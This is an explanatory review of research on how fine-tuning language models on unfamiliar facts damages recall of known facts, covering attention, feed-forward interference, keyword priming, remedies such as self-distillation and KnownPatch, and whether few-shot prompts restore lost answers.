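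The copy trained on popular subjects scored 44.5%, the copy trained on obscure ones scored 37.4%, and the original model, prompted without examples, scored 20.1%. Training on obscure facts therefore helped a good deal, but less than training on popular ones. Past the first few layers, the copy trained on obscure subjects also gave less attention to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

The copy trained on popular facts and the copy trained on less popular ones did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. The first copy's lead grew as the test included less popular questions, so the advantage of popular training facts doesn't come from their resemblance to the test questions. A developer who wants better answers about obscure people may do better to train the model on facts about famous people.

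They repeated the comparison on broader questions from PopQA, EntityQuestions and the history part of MMLU, using Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights. They summarise the loss from training on the lesser-known half of the facts as 5–10%, but elsewhere give it as 6% on PopQA, 4% on EntityQuestions and 7% on MMLU. Llama's accuracy on the history questions was 61.4% after training on the better-known half, 55.6% after the lesser-known half and 58.8% after all the data. For PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half was only slightly worse than training on the better-known half, which suggests that some well-known facts are enough to offset much of the harm from lesser-known ones. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on the validation data in all these experiments, so restricting the size of the weight change doesn't remove the effect.

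These results seem to conflict with one of Gekhman and colleagues' findings. In their experiment, training only on HighlyKnown facts gave 40.5% accuracy at the best epoch, less than the 43.6% from MaybeKnown facts. One possible reason is that the popular half of a dataset contains both kinds of fact. The example above also suggests that training on facts a model always gets right may be safe but teach it little. The step on Vanessa Angel changes attention less than a third as much as the step on Edwin Wallock, because the model is already nearly certain of her occupation.

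### When every fact of one type is new

Popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the model's knowledge directly with a dataset called Biography-Reasoning, which gives the birth year, death year, subject studied and university of 3,000 invented people. They taught 2,000 of these people to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights by continuing its pre-training on many rewordings of short biographies. They used facts about 1,000 of those people as known facts for fine-tuning and held out facts about the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people in the dataset were new to the model.

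They fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact, using either only known facts or a set in which one type was entirely new. They also tested it on real EntityQuestions facts that it knew before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| New facts in training | Birth year | Death year | Subject studied | University | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
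| Birth years | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death years | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Subjects studied | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| Universities | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the type with new facts fell by about half or more. Accuracy on the other three types barely changed, probably because the training data still contained known facts of those types. The training data contained no such facts for EntityQuestions, and the model lost about 18% of its accuracy there on average.

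Dang and colleagues then varied the share of new facts within one type. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the data, accuracy fell slowly until new facts made up most of it. When they removed those known facts, even a few new ones caused severe damage. Whether the data contained any known facts of that type mattered more than the overall share of new facts. This fits the one-layer theory, in which well-known facts with the same question token push attention back towards the subject. But removing the known facts also gave the model fewer examples of how to answer that type of question, which could explain part of the loss.

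Larger models also lost accuracy. After only one epoch at a lower learning rate, Qwen models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy on the affected type, and between 2% and 3% on the other types.

The number of training updates also mattered. In a separate test, Dang and colleagues taught the model new facts through further pre-training on question-and-answer text. With few updates, training on new birth years lowered accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With smaller batches, which meant many more updates, accuracy on known birth years fell from 41.9% to 1.9%. This agrees with the earlier finding that most of the damage comes late in training.

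### Is attention the cause?

Dang and colleagues measured how much attention the model gave to a person's name just before producing the fact about them. They averaged this over layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, where attention to names was highest. As the share of new facts rose, both accuracy and attention to names fell.

To test whether attention was causing the loss, they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the attention layers' outputs. The penalty substantially reduced the damage on the affected type and on EntityQuestions. But on EntityQuestions, attention to the subject fell more with the penalty than without it, so accuracy there recovered for some other reason. An attention layer's output depends on its value vectors as well as on how much attention each token gets. The test is therefore good evidence that changes in the attention layers' outputs contribute to the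 damage, but weaker evidence that the amount of attention to the subject is what matters.

Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts some known facts at the end of training. They tested it in the worst case, with new facts of all four types. When known facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on EntityQuestions was slightly higher. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well, and even a 5% patch worked better than mixing. The model's attention to names rose again as accuracy recovered.

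The patch also restored much of the accuracy on types of fact that it didn't include. Those facts must still have been stored in the model, since the patch couldn't have retaught them. These tests cover facts the model had learned earlier, so they don't measure how well it recalls the new ones after the patch.

### Why the damage follows wording

The one-layer theory suggests that damage should spread through tokens that questions share. Dang and colleagues tested something close to this with tasks that require a short calculation, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd. They trained the model on a task using new people, then tested it on variants of the task using known people. One variant changed "odd" to "even", reversing the meaning but keeping almost all the words. Another asked the original question in a longer, more formal way. The losses are relative to a model trained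 on the same task with known people.

| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.8% |
| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.6% |
| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the words reduced the damage much more than changing the meaning did. This makes it less likely that the model has learned a general policy of guessing, since such a policy should apply to a question however it is worded.

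The same idea has been used to explain why training on these calculation tasks reduced accuracy more, on average, on plain factual questions than on other calculation tasks. The individual results are less consistent. Accuracy on questions about what a person studied was 29.7% in the comparison model and ranged from 15.7% to 35.5% in the 12 models trained with new facts, so some of them did better than the comparison model.

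### New answers in unrelated contexts

After fine-tuning, a model can also wrongly give a newly learned answer to other questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords. One text claims that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. They trained a model on one text at a time by placing it among other training examples for 20 to 40 updates. After training on the vermilion text, the model described polluted water as often a muddy brown but possibly vermilion, and gave vermilion as a colour for sand and human skin.

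They call this priming and measure it as the average of

probability of the keyword after training / probability before training

over a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme. Because this is a ratio, it can be large even when the keyword remains very unlikely. Keywords also became more likely in prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, but much less so.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword had been in its text. Texts caused priming when the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when the probability was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. With PaLM 2, the pattern was already clear after three exposures to a text, spaced 20 updates apart.

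Sun and colleagues couldn't find the mechanism. One simple idea is that a surprising text takes a larger change to memorise, and that this change also affects other answers. In PaLM 2, priming grew with memorisation during the first few updates, but in Llama and Gemma it didn't.

Another possible explanation, which neither team tested, comes from Ghosal's one-layer network. In that network, each training step also raises the question token's own score for the trained answer, and the increase is larger when the model had given that answer a low probability. If something similar happens in a large model, "vermilion" would become more likely after any phrase about the colour of something. This would be a change in stored associations rather than in attention.

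Two remedies reduced priming while the model still learned the text. Rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, so memorising a text and spreading its keyword must depend partly on different weight changes.

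Sun and colleagues also put the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them. A keyword's initial probability then predicted priming much less well, although some keywords, such as "electrician", still showed the pattern. They did not compare the total amount of priming, so a prompt may still make its words more likely in unrelated answers.

### One attention pattern or the rule behind it

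Prompting and fine-tuning can both act through attention. In the one-layer network, fine-tuning causes false answers by changing the query and key matrices, and it can do this without altering any stored fact. These results don't fit the claim that prompts work through attention and fine-tuning works through stored associations.

A prompt changes the attention weights only in a forward pass (one run of the input through the network) that includes it, whereas fine-tuning changes how the model computes those weights for every input. After enough fine-tuning steps on obscure actors, the model gives less attention to Scott McGrew's name whenever anyone asks about his occupation, and it does the same for every other subject.

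Even within one request, a prefix can't produce quite the same effect, at least in the first layer, because it doesn't change the ratio of attention between the subject and the question token there. Fine-tuning can change that ratio from 1:1 to 3:7, which made the model call McGrew an actor.

The damage also varies by type of question, so "global" is too strong a word for it. The model uses the new weights for every request, but the losses ranged from about half or more on one type of question to almost nothing on others in the same training data.

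KnownPatch suggests that fine-tuning often changes which stored facts the model can recall, without erasing the facts. The spread of "vermilion" looks more like a new association. Full fine-tuning changes attention and feed-forward weights together, so these experiments can't show whether the attention changes or the feed-forward changes do more damage.

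## Which weights carry the damage from fine-tuning?

When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on new facts, changing only the feed-forward layers caused almost all the usual damage to old facts. Changing only the attention layers caused little damage, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. The researchers conclude that the damage comes mainly from interference, in which learning about one place changes the model's answers about places it represents similarly. Other experiments support parts of this account, though some show that changes to attention layers can cause the damage too.

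### Training one type of layer at a time

Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion weights) on 16,000 questions from EntityQuestions, half HighlyKnown and half Unknown. The questions asked about capitals, which countries places are in, and the languages and origins of creative works. The team tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts of the same types.

When every weight could change, the result matched what Gekhman and colleagues found. Accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

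They then repeated the training with some weights frozen. Each feed-forward layer in Qwen has two matrices that widen the vector and a third that returns it to its original size. They also trained these separately. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, third matrix only | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
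| Feed-forward, first two matrices only | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the feed-forward layers had almost exactly the same effect as full fine-tuning. But the model also forgot more old facts in the runs where it learned more new ones, and Kaplan and colleagues think the amount learned matters more than the type of layer. The model didn't learn many new facts in any run that trained only the attention layers, so we can't tell from the table whether training those layers would do less harm for the same amount of learning.

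When Kaplan and colleagues applied rank-16 LoRA to the whole network, the model learned about 95% of the new facts, even though LoRA at that rank trains far fewer parameters than the attention matrices contain. So attention-only training didn't fail just because it changes fewer weights.

The split may not hold for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that training the whole attention block still caused forgetting in Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). To prevent it, they had to train only one kind of attention matrix, such as the one that produces the keys. These results concern which weights are trained, and they only partly support the idea that fine-tuning acts through the feed-forward layers.

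### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three reasons why new facts might damage old ones:

- Habit: every training example rewards the model for answering, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows. The damage should then depend on how many unknown questions it sees, whatever names they contain.
- Capacity: the model has limited room, and new facts displace old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts broadly.
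- Interference: new facts disturb old ones that have similar internal representations. The damage should be worst for old facts whose subjects resemble the new subjects.

To separate these, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training settings were the same for both.

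The model learned all the new facts in every run. When those facts were about a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out known facts dropped by 39 points. When they were about random identifiers, it dropped by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many identifiers there were. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the subjects of the new facts and very little on their answers.

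A model that can store a million facts about random identifiers with so little loss hasn't run out of capacity. If it had learned a general habit of guessing, training on the random identifiers should have done as much harm as training on the names.

Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like one with pieces of random identifiers. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to measure how similar each type was to real cities in the original model's last layer. Then they trained on 10,000 places of each type.

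| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The similarities come from the model before fine-tuning, so training can't have created them. This makes them stronger evidence for interference than a simple contrast between names and identifiers would be. But a narrower version of the habit explanation is still possible. If the model learned to guess only when a name looks like the ones it trained on, the damage would follow the same order. The test also used only one relation, between places and countries.

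The new weights apply to every input, but the damage affects only some answers, as it did in Dang and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments the damage depended on the wording of the question, whereas here the wording stayed the same and the damage depended on the name the model learned about. Learning about Bergadena is much more likely to damage the model's answer about Milan than learning about Loc_fcfb46ee is.

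### How learning one fact shifts another

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject *x* has a vector *k*ₓ, its key. (This is the network's internal representation of the subject, and not the key vector of an attention head.) Each answer *y* has an output vector *u*ᵧ. A single matrix W stores all the facts, and the score of an answer is

score of *y* for *x* = *u*ᵧ · W*k*ₓ

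The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it now takes one training step on the new fact that Bergadena is in Greece. Raising the probability of "Greece" by gradient descent adds this to the matrix:

ΔW = η (*u*(Greece) − *ū*) *k*(Bergadena)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The addition is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one. To find its effect on Milan, multiply it by Milan's key. The score of any answer *y* for Milan changes by

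η *u*ᵧ · (*u*(Greece) − *ū*) × *k*(Bergadena) · *k*(Milan)

The first part depends only on the answers. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length one. Learning the new fact therefore changes the output for an old one in proportion to how much their subjects' keys overlap.

For example, take two invented numbers: "Italy" leads "Greece" by 0.2 for Milan, and the push towards "Greece" relative to "Italy" is 0.4. If the overlap is 0.71, as for the name-like places, "Greece" gains 0.4 × 0.71 = 0.284 on "Italy" and overtakes it. If the overlap is 0.45, as for the random identifiers, "Greece" gains only 0.18 and the model still answers "Italy".

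Whether a fact flips also depends on the size of its lead, or margin. A fact with a margin of 0.1 would flip in both cases. The model presumably holds MaybeKnown facts with smaller margins than HighlyKnown ones. This fits the first experiment, in which ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MaybeKnown facts from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than on HighlyKnown facts.

For WeaklyKnown facts, however, leaving unknown facts out of the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy more than including them. Accuracy fell from about 16% to 4% or 5% after fine-tuning on known facts alone, but only to about 14% when the data also included unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on well-known facts makes it harder for the model to retrieve barely known ones.

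With many new facts, the pushes go towards different answers and partly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as a decreasing function of

margin / (η √(S / d))

where d is the length of the vectors and S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old subject and every new one. More new facts or greater overlap raises S and so makes forgetting more likely.

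This formula doesn't fit all the results if the overlaps are taken from the last layer. A million random identifiers with an average overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings, but here the formula gets the ordering wrong.

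One possible reason is that part of the measured similarity is common to all the names, for instance because they all appear in the same question. That common part would make every new fact push every old fact by the same amount. Since the new facts were spread almost evenly over the countries, those pushes would mostly cancel. Only the similarity specific to particular names would then do lasting damage, and a raw cosine doesn't separate it from the common part.

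The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but they change. In the network's middle layer, the vectors for held-out subjects turned from their original directions by about 5% on the team's measure while the model learned the question format. The shift stopped there with random identifiers, but with name-like places it reached 11% and the vectors' positions relative to one another also changed.

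### Learning new facts without losing the old ones

A developer who only wants to teach a model a format can freeze most of its weights. To add facts with less damage, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the one in training:

1. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as the teacher.
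2. They went on training the model on both known and unknown facts, with a penalty whenever its probabilities moved away from the teacher's:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ · KL(teacher, model)

The KL term is that penalty, and λ, which they set to 1, controls its strength. Both parts use only the training questions, so the method doesn't need a list of which old facts to protect.

It reduced the loss on held-out known facts from about 15 points to 2. The table compares it with methods that restrict the weights directly, each at its best setting.

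| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty for moving away from saved weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC (stronger penalty on weights that matter for known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

LoRA reduced forgetting by about five points at rank 64 and three at rank 16, but self-distillation reduced it by 13. Stronger weight penalties protected more old facts only by preventing the model from learning new ones. A much stronger EWC penalty, for example, raised accuracy on held-out facts to 86.9% but lowered accuracy on new facts to 44.4%.

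The memory model suggests why. A weight penalty limits the size of the update for Bergadena regardless of how much Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's, so it restrains harmful and harmless changes alike. LoRA limits the rank of the total change, but the update can still overlap with old keys. Self-distillation instead restrains the answer probabilities, where the interference shows up. Because Milan and Bergadena have similar representations, keeping the probabilities for Bergadena close to the teacher's also helps protect the answer for Milan.

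A model can learn "Greece" even while a penalty holds it to a teacher that doesn't know the answer. In a simple case, with λ at 1 and both sets of probabilities unsoftened, the total loss is lowest when the model gives "Greece" at least half the probability and divides the rest among other answers in the same proportions as the teacher. Greedy decoding then gives the new answer. Training without the penalty keeps pushing the probability of "Greece" towards 100%. Both models count as having learned the fact when accuracy is scored, although the second is more confident.

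Kaplan and colleagues tested this explanation further by applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting fell to about 3 points, much as with the full penalty. With 76 random tokens, it stayed at about 10 points, the same as with no penalty. The penalty apparently reduces forgetting by preserving the balance among plausible answers.

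Of the teachers tested, a copy of the model saved before any training protected the old facts worst and slowed the learning of new ones, probably because it made the question format harder to learn. On the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy on held-out facts at about 95%, compared with 85% or 86% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### A test on ordinary instruction data

Most fine-tuning data isn't a list of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of varied instructions with model answers. They tested it on 229 facts that the original model knew well and that were related to the training data. To judge the quality of its replies, they gave it 200 instructions and had a larger Llama model choose between each reply and a reference answer.

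| Training | Replies preferred to the reference | Known facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 82.1% → 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% → 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 81.7% → 86.0% |

The original model's replies won 38.8% of the time. All three kinds of training improved its replies, and the two protective methods also made the model more factually accurate than it was before training.

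The differences are small, though. Ordinary fine-tuning lost 2.6 points overall, which is about six questions out of 229. Kaplan and colleagues also report a drop of 7.4 points from a peak of 86.9%, but ordinary fine-tuning reached that peak after three epochs, so stopping there would have given the best factual score in the experiment. The scores for replies are also noisy, and the untrained model scored from 37.8% to 39.8% in repeated tests. The results show that protecting facts needn't ruin instruction-following, but they don't establish which method is best.

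### Does attention still play a part?

Under Ghosal and colleagues' theory, training on little-known facts should reduce attention to subjects even if the model never learns those facts. Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only run comes close to testing this. The attention matrices could change freely and half the training questions were unknown, yet accuracy on held-out facts ended only 2.7 points below that of a model trained on known facts alone. So changes to the attention weights can't explain most of the damage in this model.

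The test isn't decisive, however. The other half of the data was HighlyKnown, which in the same theory counteracts the loss of attention. Attention can also shift while its matrices are frozen, because feed-forward updates change the vectors those matrices receive. Some of the damage from feed-forward training might still happen through attention. Kaplan and colleagues measured changes in the vectors but not in how much attention subjects received.

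*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) concludes that fine-tuning on new facts corrupts associations in the feed-forward layers. The researchers trained a small transformer on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it had learned about the first group, before it had learned much about the second. Its attention patterns changed very little throughout, and the main effects also appeared in a simple network with no attention. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly.

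This conflicts with the results of Ghosal's and Dang's teams, who studied larger models and found that attention to subjects fell. The difference may come from the data, since Zucchet and colleagues used biographies with a fixed structure and the others used questions. Stable attention patterns don't rule out changes to the rest of the attention layer, including the value matrix.

Research on where models store facts doesn't show which weights carry the damage either. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models, including the small Qwen 2.5 that Kaplan and colleagues trained. They scrambled the subject of a question, then restored the output of one part of the network to see how far the right answer recovered. In most GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effect. In Qwen models, early attention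 layers also had a large effect, and blocking them substantially reduced the number of relevant words the model could produce about a subject.

Another of Choe and colleagues' tests instead suggested that the feed-forward layers matter more. When they kept the damaged version of the most influential attention layers in the small Qwen model, the recovery shrank by only 8%, compared with 84% for the feed-forward layers. They trust the blocking test more, because information can bypass a single damaged attention layer. But early attention also combines the pieces of a name into one representation, as Zucchet and colleagues describe. Even if the feed-forward layers store the fact, blocking early attention could leave them without the complete name they need to look it up. The results therefore show that Qwen needs early attention to recall facts, but they are weaker evidence that it stores them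 there.

Attention-only training works much better for skills than for facts. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained models that read both images and text on five tasks, including counting objects and telling the time from clocks. Training the whole language model raised scores on the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered scores on other tests by 23.3. Training only the attention matrices gave a gain of 24.9 and a loss of 0.6. Training only the first two feed-forward matrices gave a gain of 30.5 and a loss of 2.1.

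Zhu and colleagues found that training the full feed-forward layers on counting also made a model more likely to use numbers when describing ordinary pictures. They think much of the apparent forgetting is this kind of shift in the model's output, and some of it reversed when they trained the model on a different skill. Two of them also worked on the Kaplan paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Together, the studies suggest that a model can learn a format or a skill through attention but may need the feed-forward layers to learn thousands of separate facts.

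Dividing the weights by layer type is also coarse. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* reported in 2025 that most of the change from fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 billion weights) was in a small subset of the weights. Restoring weights to their original values, starting with those that had changed most, showed that many of the changes didn't improve performance and may have made it worse.

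### Hidden facts and eroded facts

None of this shows whether the old facts are gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet (2026), argue that fine-tuning temporarily hides many old facts together while slowly wearing away individual ones.

Researchers trained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people. Each group's answers, such as hometowns and employers, came from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered without any retraining on them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly, without the initial collapse.

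Palit and colleagues explain this with a memory model similar to Kaplan's. All questions about hometowns are worded alike, so their keys share a part. If the new answers all come from one half, every training step shifts the answers for all the old facts towards that half. The network also rescales its vectors to a fixed length, so as this common shift grows, the part that identifies each person shrinks. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reduces it. Changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

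Subtracting the average change from the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. This transformer had no feed-forward layers, so its attention layers must have stored the facts. Most of the average change came from the attention matrices that carry content, and very little came from the query and key matrices. Attention layers can therefore lose facts for a different reason from the one Ghosal and colleagues propose. Palit and colleagues saw the same three phases when they added feed-forward layers.

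They then fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights, on new facts with answers that the old facts didn't use. Recall of old facts collapsed and recovered as before when the new facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name gives a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training doesn't undo it. But they tested only one pre-trained model, and the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

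In both cases, removing the single largest direction from the change to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on new ones. Much of the loss in OLMo therefore came from the model failing to retrieve facts that were still stored in its weights.

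The interference Kaplan and colleagues describe looks more like the slow decline. In their main test with invented places, the new facts used the same countries as the old ones and spread them almost evenly, so little pushed every answer in one direction. The old subjects' vectors also moved relative to one another rather than only shifting together. According to Palit and colleagues, further training doesn't reverse this kind of forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues leave open whether the model loses the facts themselves or only its ability to recall them.

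## Can a prompt make up for what fine-tuning did, and can fine-tuning weaken a prompt?

A model fine-tuned on facts it didn't already know answers other questions less accurately than one fine-tuned on facts it knew. On short factual questions, a few solved examples in the prompt can close most of this gap. On MMLU, examples raised accuracy but usually widened the gap.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a prompt. During instruction tuning, models at first rely more on text in the prompt that contradicts what they know, but then rely on it less, even when the prompt tells them to use only that text.

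### Adding examples after fine-tuning

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) on either known facts or an equal number of unknown ones. They tested each model at its most accurate point in training ("early stopping") and again once training had converged. They asked each question on its own, then with a few solved examples before it, drawn from the known training facts. Some prompts also included a short analysis, written by GPT-4o, of the person or place in each example, to get the model to write a similar analysis before answering.

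The table shows Llama's results at early stopping, as FActScores for the biographies and percentages of correct answers for the rest. The prompts for EntityQuestions and PopQA included the analyses.

| Test | Trained on unknown facts, no examples | Trained on known facts, no examples | Trained on unknown facts, examples | Trained on known facts, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 28.25 | 40.30 | 41.55 | 43.45 |
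| PopQA | 31.28 | 36.81 | 39.82 | 38.77 |
| MMLU | 34.94 | 37.49 | 54.80 | 67.60 |
| Biographies | 55.50 | 58.25 | 55.20 | 58.20 |

On EntityQuestions, the prompt cut the gap between the two models from 12 points to 2. On PopQA, the model trained on unknown facts moved slightly ahead. On MMLU, both models improved greatly, but the gap grew from under 3 points to almost 13. Examples made almost no difference to the biographies.

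Most of the gain on EntityQuestions came from the examples. With examples alone, the two models scored 39.10% and 41.75%. The analyses mattered more after convergence, when the model trained on unknown facts scored only 32.10% with examples alone and 38.95% with examples and analyses. A plausible reason is that written reasoning puts related facts into the model's context, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments.

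The choice of examples also mattered. With examples drawn from unknown facts, the weaker model reached 36.60% accuracy at early stopping. Rewording the questions instead of adding examples lowered accuracy and left a large gap.

The MMLU scores probably reflect more than factual recall. Llama scored only 10 to 12 points above the 25% expected from guessing after training on MMLU, but 66% or 67% on a sample of MMLU questions after training on EntityQuestions. Training on MMLU may have disrupted how the model presented its answers more than it disrupted its knowledge, and the examples may have partly corrected this.

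### Why the comparison favours the prompt

Gong and colleagues counted a fact as known if at least one few-shot prompt brought out the answer, trying ten sets of examples for EntityQuestions, three for PopQA and one for MMLU. Training on known facts therefore teaches a model to give, without examples, answers that it could already give with them. Adding examples later partly repeats that training, so the examples should help the other model more. Perhaps the gap narrowed because the examples and the training bring out many of the same facts, rather than because the examples repair damage.

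They also tried three sets of examples at test time and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. The stronger model had to use the same set, even if another suited it better. EntityQuestions had 2,000 test questions, so sampling error on a score is only about one point. Picking whichever of three similar prompts scored highest by chance can't explain why the gap shrinks by 10 points, but it could explain the one-point lead on PopQA. The selection would matter more if the three sets differed greatly in quality.

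The comparison also leaves out the original model's score on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether examples restore a fine-tuned model's earlier accuracy or only raise it to the level of another fine-tuned model.

Even so, the results are good evidence that many of the missing answers were still in the weights. The examples don't state the facts being tested, so apart from lucky guesses, an answer the model gives only with examples must come from knowledge it has stored. At least part of the harm from fine-tuning is therefore that the model has trouble retrieving facts it still stores when given the question alone, and the prompt helps it retrieve them. Palit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by editing the weights. Neither result shows what happened to the facts the model still couldn't recall.

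The repair is also narrow in scope, because it works only for requests that include the examples.

A few-shot test can hide real differences between training sets. Gong and colleagues trained models on either 561 PopQA questions or the full 11,409, and found comparable accuracy once the prompt contained examples. They warn that researchers often use such prompts to compare methods of selecting training data. A developer whose users will ask questions without examples should test the model that way.

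### A graph of lasting and temporary links

Gong and colleagues explain their results with a graph for each relation, such as "is married to". Every name is a point. An arrow runs from Caitlin Thomas to Dylan Thomas if the model answers "Dylan Thomas" when asked whom she married. Other links join names with similar embeddings.

Fine-tuning on a fact adds a lasting arrow from its subject to its answer. It can also add arrows between their neighbours, because a weight update that changes the output for one name also changes it for similar names. Gong and colleagues argue that the names in known facts usually have many neighbours, so learning one such fact adds several arrows, while learning an unknown fact usually adds only one. Ghosal and colleagues explain the harm differently, with a theory about attention to the subject.

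A few-shot prompt adds links from subjects to answers for the facts in its examples and for similar facts. Written reasoning links a subject to its answer through related facts. Both kinds of link disappear when the prompt is removed.

If K is the set of arrows in the model trained on known facts, U the set in the model trained on unknown facts, and P the set that the prompt adds, then

gap without the prompt = λ(|K| − |U|)

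gap with the prompt = λ(|K ∪ P| − |U ∪ P|)

where λ is a positive constant and the bars count arrows. An arrow that a model already has doesn't count twice, so the prompt helps most where arrows are missing.

Suppose K covers 60 of 100 test facts and U covers 40. A prompt adds arrows for 30 facts, of which K already covers 20 and U already covers 8. K now covers 60 + 30 − 20 = 70 facts and U covers 40 + 30 − 8 = 62, so the gap shrinks from 20 facts to 8.

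But this depends on K already having more of the prompt's arrows than U does. If K had 8 of them and U had 20, the models would cover 82 and 50 facts, and the gap would grow to 32. The proof of the theorem that a prompt narrows the gap assumes that K has more of these arrows, which is presumably not true on MMLU, where the gap usually grew. The part of the proof about written reasoning also assumes that the prompt supplies a path to the right answer. In the experiments, the prompt supplied analyses only for the solved examples, and the model had to write its own for the test question.

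The theorem about the original gap has a more basic problem. It assumes that arrows are spread evenly over all possible pairs of names, and concludes that the model with more arrows answers more test questions correctly. But taken literally, the definition gives each subject one arrow, to the model's most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so both models have the same number of arrows. The argument works only if we count just the correct arrows, and then it nearly amounts to the claim that the model with more right answers is more accurate. The claim that known facts add more arrows rests on an informal argument about a one-layer transformer.

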